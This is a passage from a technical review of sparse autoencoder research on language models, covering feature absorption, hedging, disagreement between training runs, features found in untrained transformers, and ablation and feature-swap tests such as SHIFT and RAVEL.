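where $s$ is the probe direction at length 1. They then repeated the ablation with $d'$, which takes away everything else that the feature adds but leaves the first-letter component in place. The large effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the small component that feature 1085 shares with the probe. This is only one word in one dictionary, but the two ablations explain where the missing direction went and show that later layers depend on it.

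### The absorption rate

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, they proceed as follows:

1. They find the letter's main features, including any splits, with the k-sparse probe that they use to count splits.
2. They collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fires. If there are more than 200, they take a random sample.
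3. They estimate the effect of ablating each feature on those tokens, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. They count a token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. Splits such as the one between lower-case and upper-case L don't count as absorption, because the second step requires all the main features to be silent.

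The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the results shouldn't depend much on the exact values. Absorbing features typically had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cut-off. They judged that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0.

The toy model helps explain why the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. A word can absorb a letter only if it has its own feature, and a wider dictionary has room for more single-word features. A lower L0 requires a heavier penalty on each active feature, so leaving the general one silent reduces the training loss more. The researchers saw no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

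The absorption rate probably undercounts absorption. It misses partial absorption, because it counts a case only when the main features are completely silent. It also misses cases in which several features share the parent's direction, because one feature must have a much larger effect than the rest for the case to count. The metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer. After that, ablating anything at the word's position has little effect, whether or not absorption has occurred.

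### SAEBench's score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, changed the metric to cover these cases. They replaced ablation with a calculation of how much each feature contributes along the probe direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the letter's main features, and $A$ the total contribution of the other features that point towards the letter. If $M$ falls short of the amount in the model's own activation, the token's absorption score is

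$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and the benchmark reports 1 minus that average so that higher is better.

In the toy model case with both true features at full strength, the parent's feature contributes 0.22 and the child's 0.78, so the new score is 0.78. The original metric counts no absorption here, because the parent's feature fired. The new score can also be used at every layer, since it no longer depends on an effect on the model's answer.

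But the new score no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction. Its default settings require no minimum similarity to the probe and allow any number of absorbing features, so small accidental overlaps can add to $A$. More active features should produce more of these overlaps, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. Accidental overlap therefore can't explain that trend, although it may inflate the score of any single dictionary.

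Absorption worsened with width in all seven types of autoencoder tested at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. It also worsened with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million features, for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Over the same range, the automated scores for feature labels improved. As a dictionary grows, its features can become easier to describe while its general features fail to fire on more of the inputs their labels describe.

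General features returned in wide enough dictionaries for the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied. In Gemma's residual stream, however, general first-letter features show no sign of returning in dictionaries of up to a million features at a comparable L0. The results at higher L0 are more encouraging, and agree with Peng and colleagues' view that overly strict sparsity is the main problem. Narrowing the dictionary isn't a simple fix, because a dictionary that is too narrow mixes correlated concepts into a single feature, an error called hedging.

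Later studies found absorption on a similar or larger scale. Jin and colleagues trained batch TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 features active on average. Using SAEBench's code, they measured average absorption of 0.19 over five training runs, compared with 0.04 for Matryoshka dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues, in their geometric study of concept learning, found absorption on 35% of the tokens for one letter. They also report that absorption can be measured from labels and feature activations alone, without training a probe.

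### In what sense is the exception spurious?

Feature 6510 fires on words that start with S, except "short" and any other words whose own features have absorbed the letter. This accurately describes when the feature fires, but it is a mistake to treat the exception as part of what the model represents.

The evidence suggests that these exceptions come from the dictionary rather than the model. The probe finds the first letter of "short" along the same direction as for other S words. The model answers correctly when asked for the letter, and its answer depends on that direction. Chanin and colleagues also found that dictionaries for the same model differed widely in which letters they absorbed. In the toy model, the exception must come from the dictionary, because the experimenters built in a parent and a child but no true feature for "parent without child".

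The error is therefore in the encoder, which determines when the feature fires. The decoder direction of feature 6510 still matches "starts with S" well, so turning the feature up could add the right concept. Turning it off would do nothing on "short", where it is already inactive. The "short" feature fires on the right word, but its decoder direction contains more than the concept in its label.

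In the projection test, the model used only the first-letter component of feature 1085 for the spelling task, so it can use the parts of the feature separately even though they always occur together. This partly answers the objection that a combined direction is a good unit for "short" because the word always starts with S.

Zhang and colleagues describe hierarchy and absorption as the same relation at different levels of sparsity. If the sparsity setting allows both features to be active, the parent fires along with the child, and the pair looks like a hierarchy. Under a stricter setting, the parent stays silent when the child fires, which looks like an exception to the parent's label. This supports the view that the exception comes from the sparsity setting rather than the language model, because changing the setting doesn't change the model.

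Labels are based on passages that activate a feature, so they don't show where it stays silent. Someone would have to test feature 6510 on "short" or another absorbed word to discover the gap. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most for features meant to detect something like bias or deception, where a detector with unknown exceptions could miss important cases.

### Beyond first letters

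The proof doesn't depend on spelling. Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "India" implies "Asia". There is less direct evidence of absorption in such hierarchies, partly because researchers have kept using first letters. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder built around hierarchies, still measures absorption with the first-letter task. The task is practical because labels take no effort to produce, a word always implies its first letter, and the model can answer with a single token.

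Hierarchies of meaning are less strict than those of spelling. A model may process "pig" in a passage about piggy banks without representing much about mammals. In the toy experiment with 95% co-occurrence, the parent feature fired more weakly but didn't stop firing. If the same holds for semantic hierarchies, they should show partial absorption more often than complete silence like feature 6510's on "short", and the original absorption rate would miss most of these partial cases.

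*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter benchmark to families of concepts in GPT-2. It measures the average share of a concept's direction that other features carry. It also measures full absorption, where all the main features are silent and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the direction. These measures allow spelling to be compared with meaning on one scale. Unlike the ablations on "short", however, contributions along a probe don't establish that the model uses them.

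Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied word families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They use "absorption" for something close to the reverse: features for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single feature for fruit. In their model, each child is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are active at once, using one feature for each costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active feature. Using the parent's feature alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

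$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When only one child is active, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. In the alternative, every child's feature contains the parent's direction, as happened with "short". A result about absorption in this sense therefore can't confirm or refute the first-letter findings.

Their evidence from a real model is also mixed. In dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small open model, the test they had fixed in advance failed. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, and the result was +0.41. A different measure, based on decoder directions and developed after that failure, gave −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another on new word families. This suggests that decoder directions reflect families of meaning, but it doesn't show whether a "fruit" feature fails to fire on the word "apple".

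The closest evidence on that question comes from image encoders. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of autoencoder on the activations of three image encoders, including the one in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. They looked for pairs of parent and child concepts, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket", and distinguished two forms of absorption. In the hard form, the child's feature fires and the parent's does not. In the soft form, both fire, but the parent's feature weakens as the child's grows stronger. The toy model predicts the soft form, because a child's feature that carries part of the parent's direction supplies more of that direction when the feature fires more strongly.

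In ordinary TopK dictionaries, the parent's feature was often weaker than the child's, and the two activations were only weakly correlated. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced the hard form of absorption but remained prone to the soft form. The pattern was similar across the three encoders, which suggests that it comes from how the autoencoders are trained.

Some of the mismatch may be legitimate. An encoder can be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, and then the more specific feature should fire more strongly. For most of their dictionaries, Grandien and colleagues had no independent list of parent and child features, and they identified pairs by how often one feature fires when the other does. A parent that did not fire on most of a child's images would therefore not have been paired with that child. Their results are good evidence of soft absorption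 in hierarchies of meaning, but they can't show how common the hard form is.

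## Which features exist only because of how the autoencoder was trained?

Absorption occurs only when the dictionary has room for both the parent and the child feature. When it has room for only one, that feature also picks up part of the other concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this error and showed that ordinary correlations between concepts can cause it, so it could affect almost any feature. Features also depend on the sparsity setting and the random initialization. Some features with good labels appear even when the language model is untrained.

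### Hedging

The simplest toy model has two true features, A and B, which are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they appear. Its autoencoder has a single feature. A appears in 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often B appears with and without A.

| Relation | B when A is present | B when A is absent | What the feature learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A |
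| B is A's child | 20% | 0% | A plus some B |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A plus some B, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

The squared error explains this pattern. Suppose the feature fires at strength 1 exactly when A is present. The decoder offset, which the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, then does best by supplying B at its average level in inputs without A. The feature does best by supplying A plus the average change in B that comes with it. If $a$ and $b$ are the two true directions, the best decoder direction is

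$$d = a + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\, b.$$

The bracket is zero when A and B are independent, positive when they tend to occur together, and negative when they tend to exclude each other.

In practice the encoder mixes the concepts too. Take the case where B is A's child, and suppose the feature encodes and decodes with the same vector of length 1, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from A towards B, with no offset. If A occurs alone in a share $r$ of inputs and with B in a share $q$, the average squared error is

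$$r\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/r$. In the toy data $r$ is 0.20 and $q$ is 0.05, so the best angle is about 13 degrees, and the B component is just under a quarter the size of the A component. The trained autoencoder learned roughly this mixture.

A stronger L1 penalty removes the mixing only when the concepts are positively correlated and B sometimes occurs alone. In that case, adding B to the encoder makes the feature fire on more inputs, which the penalty discourages. Adding a child concept to its parent's feature causes no extra firing, because the child never occurs without the parent. Subtracting a negatively correlated concept also causes no extra firing.

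When the autoencoder had a second feature, it correctly learned concepts that were only correlated, but a parent concept and its child produced absorption. A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging and increases absorption. Hedging lowers the reconstruction error when a concept has no feature, and a wider dictionary gives more concepts their own. Absorption increases because more parents and children then both have features. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction intact, whereas hedging changes both the encoder and the decoder.

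Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used that difference to look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary, added 64 new features and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose whatever the new features now supply. They also trained a copy on the same text without the new features. Relative to that copy, they measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, then subtracted the movement expected for 64 random directions. Hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 features.

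In one case they added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that links style sheets and other files to a page. Before that, turning up the "rel" feature would also have added some of the style-sheet direction.

### Too few active features

An autoencoder can mix concepts even when its dictionary has room for every true feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five true features, with the fifth correlated with each of the other four. Each feature was present in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. An autoencoder with five features and an L0 of 2 learned them all exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct solution even when it started there. Four of its features came to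 include part of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation.

Negative correlations are more worrying, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. One example is a feature for French poetry that acquires a negative "Harry Potter" component.

They found the same thing with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture. At an L0 of 18, some were still mixtures, but many were correct. Training doesn't correct the mixtures at low L0 because they reduce the loss. The trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

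This undermines the common practice of comparing autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Below the true L0, a perfect dictionary would have a higher reconstruction error than one that mixes features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. One way to estimate it is to measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since features that share mixed-in concepts point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of features also worked best as classifiers on more than 100 tasks at around that L0.

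Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, including the one whose S feature misses "short", which has an L0 of 59. But 200 isn't a general target, because it comes from a few layers of two small models, and the curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single correct value, because at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's features seemed less mixed than at 200 and others more mixed.

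Steering with a mixed feature could add several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain disappointing steering results, but they did not run steering experiments to check.

### A test with known answers

When autoencoders fail on language models, the reason could be that the models don't represent concepts as directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ruled this out by generating data in which every concept is a direction. The data has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each input. Most of these features are rare, many belong to hierarchies, and their occurrences are correlated. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on this data, with 4,096 features each and L0 values from 15 to 45.

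Each learned feature served as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best average F1, about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common true features, so the information needed to detect those features was available.

The autoencoders that reconstructed the data best did not learn the best features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose active features one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped more, these autoencoders reconstructed the data better but learned worse features. Stronger correlations between true features also improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. Korznikov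 and colleagues found a larger gap in their own synthetic data, where autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only about 9% of the true features.

Synthetic data can also test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied SAEBench's scores to autoencoders trained on this data, to a perfect dictionary and to three deliberately damaged ones. The audit also measured how much scores vary between repeated runs and whether they track progress during training. Two scores meant to measure how selectively a few features can remove a concept failed more than one of these checks.

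The dictionaries in SynthSAEBench have a quarter as many features as the data, which makes hedging hard to avoid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic and want methods that work despite it. According to the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, even a small dictionary finds the most common true features at the right sparsity. This is compatible with hedging, because they count a direction as recovered once its similarity to the true one passes a threshold. The hedged feature in the toy model has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with A, so it could pass a fairly strict threshold, but steering with it would still add some B.

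SynthSAEBench can't show how common these errors are in language models. Their frequency depends on how many true features a model has and how those features overlap and correlate, which the benchmark's designers had to guess.

### The same data with a different random start

If a dictionary depended only on the language model and the text, retraining it with a different random seed should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed.

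Their matching rule pairs the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. It does this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

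The overlap fell with wider dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93% across five retrainings of a dictionary with only 15 features.

Two random dictionaries also resemble each other a little. Among $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly

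$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

For the Pythia 160M dictionaries this is about 0.16. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore far beyond chance, and the 42% reflects real agreement.

The baseline matters more for studies that report average similarity. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) compared dictionaries for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. On Pythia 410M, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline with enough training, at every width tested. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from stopping training too early. However, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder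 Decoder Reproducibility* found that agreement on when features fire lags behind agreement on their directions.

However, more training may not make every feature reappear across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, a looser rule, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did.

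Removing the unstable features from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. The labels of unstable features also described fragments of spelling more often, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels of stable features.

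Yet the unstable features weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently. In the circle of dates, for example, the three directions that reproduce every date would do so equally well after any rotation, so the random initialization may determine where they point. In such cases, the region is a property of the model's activations, but the way it is divided into features is arbitrary.

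Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a feature is correct either. Hedging follows from correlations in the data, so every run is likely to mix the same concepts. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure. Reporting it would expose arbitrary features, but not errors that every run shares.

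### Features from an untrained model

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any feature found in it must come from the text, the architecture or the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

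| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers with the same mean and variance replace every weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the vectors that represent tokens stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before training began |
| Control | The trained model, with a new random vector as input each time a token occurs |

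The TopK autoencoders had 32 features active at a time and 64 times as many features in total as the activation has entries. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the scoring model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For Pythia 6.9B, the label scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar for the trained and random versions. Using ten times as much text for two of the models gave similar results.

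Random weights can produce such scores because they pass on structure from the input. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which concepts or words are present. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions change, but the same sparse $z$ describes the result. A real transformer also has nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments, small random networks with nonlinear steps preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so the network has no such structure to preserve.

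The features support this explanation. In the random versions of Pythia 6.9B, one feature fired on "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "tasks". In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 fired on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and also had labels that predicted their activation well.

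Not every feature is therefore spurious. The "trainers" feature does detect the word, so its high score is accurate. But the score is not evidence that the model has learned something, which is all that Heap and colleagues claim.

The reply doesn't show that the features found in trained models depend on training, because a trained model's dictionary can also contain detectors for single words, many of which might have appeared even if the model had never been trained. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model, which would show how much of a dictionary's score the text and architecture can produce alone.

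## Does removing or swapping a feature change what the model does?

A feature can have a good label, reappear in every training run and still have no effect on the language model's answers. To test whether a feature affects the answers, researchers have to remove it (ablation) or replace its value with the one it takes on another text (a swap) and see how the output changes.

### Removing a feature

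When a researcher ablates feature $i$ and restores the reconstruction error, the model continues from $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$. If $m$ is a number read from the output, such as the logit of the correct answer, the feature's effect is

$$m(x) - m\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big).$$

Some studies, including *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), leave the error out and remove the feature from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The matching baseline is then the intact reconstruction:

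$$m(\hat{x}) - m\big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i\big).$$

Both comparisons are fair because the two runs in each differ only in the feature. Comparing the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks the feature is unfair, because the reconstruction error also affects the result. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits with the original activation, by 3 with the reconstruction, and by 2.9 with the reconstruction without the feature. The lead falls by 2.1 logits from the first run to the last, but the reconstruction error accounts for 2.0 of that and the feature for only 0.1.

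The two fair versions can still give different results. A restored error may contain part of the concept and make up for the missing feature. Leaving the error out prevents this but gives the later layers a damaged input, so they may rely on the feature more or less than usual.

Removing almost any active feature disturbs the model a little, so a fall in $m$ also needs a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablating small sets of features linked to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Each control set contained the same number of other features, with similar firing rates and strengths. On one task, removing nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features left it at 93.6% on average. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type, though by only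 4.3 percentage points in the weakest case.

A control can also show that features which pass the usual checks have no more effect than random ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examines a small network that forecasts volatility from option prices. Using the usual checks, the researchers found five stable families of concepts in the autoencoder's features. But when they compared interventions on these features with interventions on random ones, only one family had a larger effect. Linear probes could read several of the other concepts from the features, so the autoencoder had encoded information that the network apparently didn't use.

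### When removal changes nothing

Removing a feature may have no effect for several reasons. The feature may have been inactive, as the S feature was on "short", leaving nothing to remove. Another feature may do the same job, in which case only removing both changes the answer. Later layers may also recover the information from a different token. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of model personas, gives these last two possibilities as its reasons for preferring steering to ablation.

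A null result therefore shows only that the feature was unnecessary at that layer and token, on those prompts and by that measure, so the model may still use the concept.

Measuring a feature's effect by logits alone can mislead, because logits can shift without changing the model's answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the school, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Some features fired for particular names. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits when the answer was the name that feature fired for, and had almost no effect otherwise. Yet with 15 such features ablated together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Munigety concluded that the model has redundant pathways.

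The results can also be explained more simply, without redundant pathways. The right name started with a 3.7-logit advantage, so losing 0.7 would seldom change the model's answer. The ten most selective features belonged to ten different names out of 16, so for most prompts, removing all ten should remove no more than one useful feature. The expected average fall is 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42 logits, and the measured fall was 0.39. The model may well have redundant pathways, but testing for them would require removing several features for the same name.

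Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a much larger test on features that respond to a single word, where there is little doubt about what the feature should do. Ablating these features significantly lowered the model's logit for the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, which spanned seven combinations of model and autoencoder collection. The effects were often small. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the sample, and ablating one lowered the logit by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.52 for numbers and digits.

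The result also depended on who had trained the dictionary. With Llama Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Llama models, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues report that removing a word's feature can ruin a model's prediction with one collection and barely affect the same model's prediction with another. Because the model's own computation is identical in both cases, ablation measures how much of a concept a dictionary represents in one feature, as well as how much the model relies on the concept.

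### Sparse feature circuits and SHIFT

Some of the strongest early evidence that models use these features came from ablating them in groups. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated every feature and every reconstruction error in Pythia-70M as a component of the model, then searched for the few components that account for a given behaviour.

One behaviour was choosing a verb to agree with its subject. "The teacher" should lead to "is", and "The teachers" to "are". Here $m$ is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. To measure a feature's effect exactly, the researchers would have to run the model on the singular text with that feature set to its value from the plural text. Doing this for every feature takes too long, so they estimated the effect from the slope of $m$:

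$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{plural}} - f_i^{\text{singular}}\big).$$

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the features at once. For better accuracy, they used the slopes at ten points between the two values. The parts with the largest effects form the circuit.

To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the full model's performance remained:

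$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part set to its average. Fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons, the single entries of the model's vectors, were needed to account for half. This comparison favors the features because some of the parts are reconstruction errors, each of which is an entire vector, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The reverse test, which ablates parts of the circuit, is more convincing. Ablating only a few parts destroyed the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to do the same damage.

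Marks and colleagues then used ablation to correct a biased classifier, using a method called SHIFT. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and ablated them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The table gives accuracies in percent. A classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly only about half the time.

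| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so the researchers had to use the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons. SHIFT did better without that data. It also matched the profession accuracy the researchers got by using the balanced data to pick the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender. The human judgements therefore predicted the effect of removing features.

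The evidence is limited to groups of features in a very small model. People judged the features using both the texts that activated each one and the words it made more or less likely. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reported that in models trained on artificial grammars, intervening on features with clear meanings did not have the intended effects.

SHIFT hasn't led to a reliable way of ranking dictionaries either. SAEBench includes an automated score derived from SHIFT, computed after removing the features most associated with an unwanted attribute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that with 500 features removed, the score gets worse as an autoencoder trains, so it would rank an almost untrained dictionary above a trained one.

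### Swapping Tokyo into Paris

Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature. A swap tests more specifically whether a set of features carries one fact without affecting the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the standard test, *RAVEL*, from entities with several known attributes, such as a city's country, language, continent and time zone.

A test of the country features runs as follows:

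1. The model reads a sentence about Tokyo, and the researcher records the feature values at the city's name.
2. The model reads a prompt about Paris. At the word "Paris", the researcher replaces the values of the country features with those from Tokyo and leaves the other features alone.
3. The researcher decodes the result, puts it back into the model and reads the answer.

| Prompt | Usual answer | Desired answer after the swap |
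|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan |
| People in Paris speak | French | French |

The score has two parts. Cause is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to Tokyo's. Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays that of Paris, averaged over the attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

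Unlike ablation, a swap uses values that the model produces for some text. The resulting combination of values can still be unnatural, since no text describes a city that is in Japan but otherwise has all the attributes of Paris.

Scores near 0.5 are poor. The test uses mostly prompts that the model already answers correctly, so an intervention with no effect has a Cause near 0 and an Isolation near 1, which gives a score of about 0.5. A perfect swap of the entire activation would change every answer and also score about 0.5. A score of 1 may be unattainable, because Huang and colleagues found some pairs of attributes, such as country and language, that no supervised method could fully separate.

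The first results were discouraging. In Llama 2 7B, an autoencoder with 16,384 features did no better than leaving the model unchanged, scoring 0.49 on new entities and 0.47 on new prompts. The best method, which learns its directions from labelled swaps, scored 0.60 and 0.66. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested four public autoencoders by trying to change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. The autoencoders struggled to match the model's raw neurons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a broader benchmark, also found features no better than neurons at locating the variables that a model uses, and a supervised method again did best.

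In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues changed the test to use a trained mask that selects which features' values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. For Gemma 2 2B, a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features scores 0.71 on this version. The audit of SAEBench repeated the evaluation on the same dictionary and found a spread of only 0.001 in the score.

A trained mask tests the dictionary more than it tests any single feature, because it can select any combination from tens of thousands of features, including ones whose labels have nothing to do with countries. A high score shows that some set of features in the dictionary changes the country without changing much else, but not that a feature labelled "Japan" would do so alone.

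### Features that match but never fire

Many studies count a feature as correct when its decoder direction is close enough to a reference direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such a match guarantees that the feature has a causal effect. The best-known result, which needs careful reading, is that "up to 77%" of features recovered this way had no causal effect.

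Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 true features into eight dimensions. The network dropped ten and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained two TopK autoencoders on its activations, each with 128 features. One allowed four active features per input and worked well, while the other allowed 13 and was deliberately poor. For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the learned feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and gave the network 500 inputs containing only that true feature. If the matched learned feature didn't fire on any of them, Bal called it causally inert, since ablating an inactive feature can't change the output.

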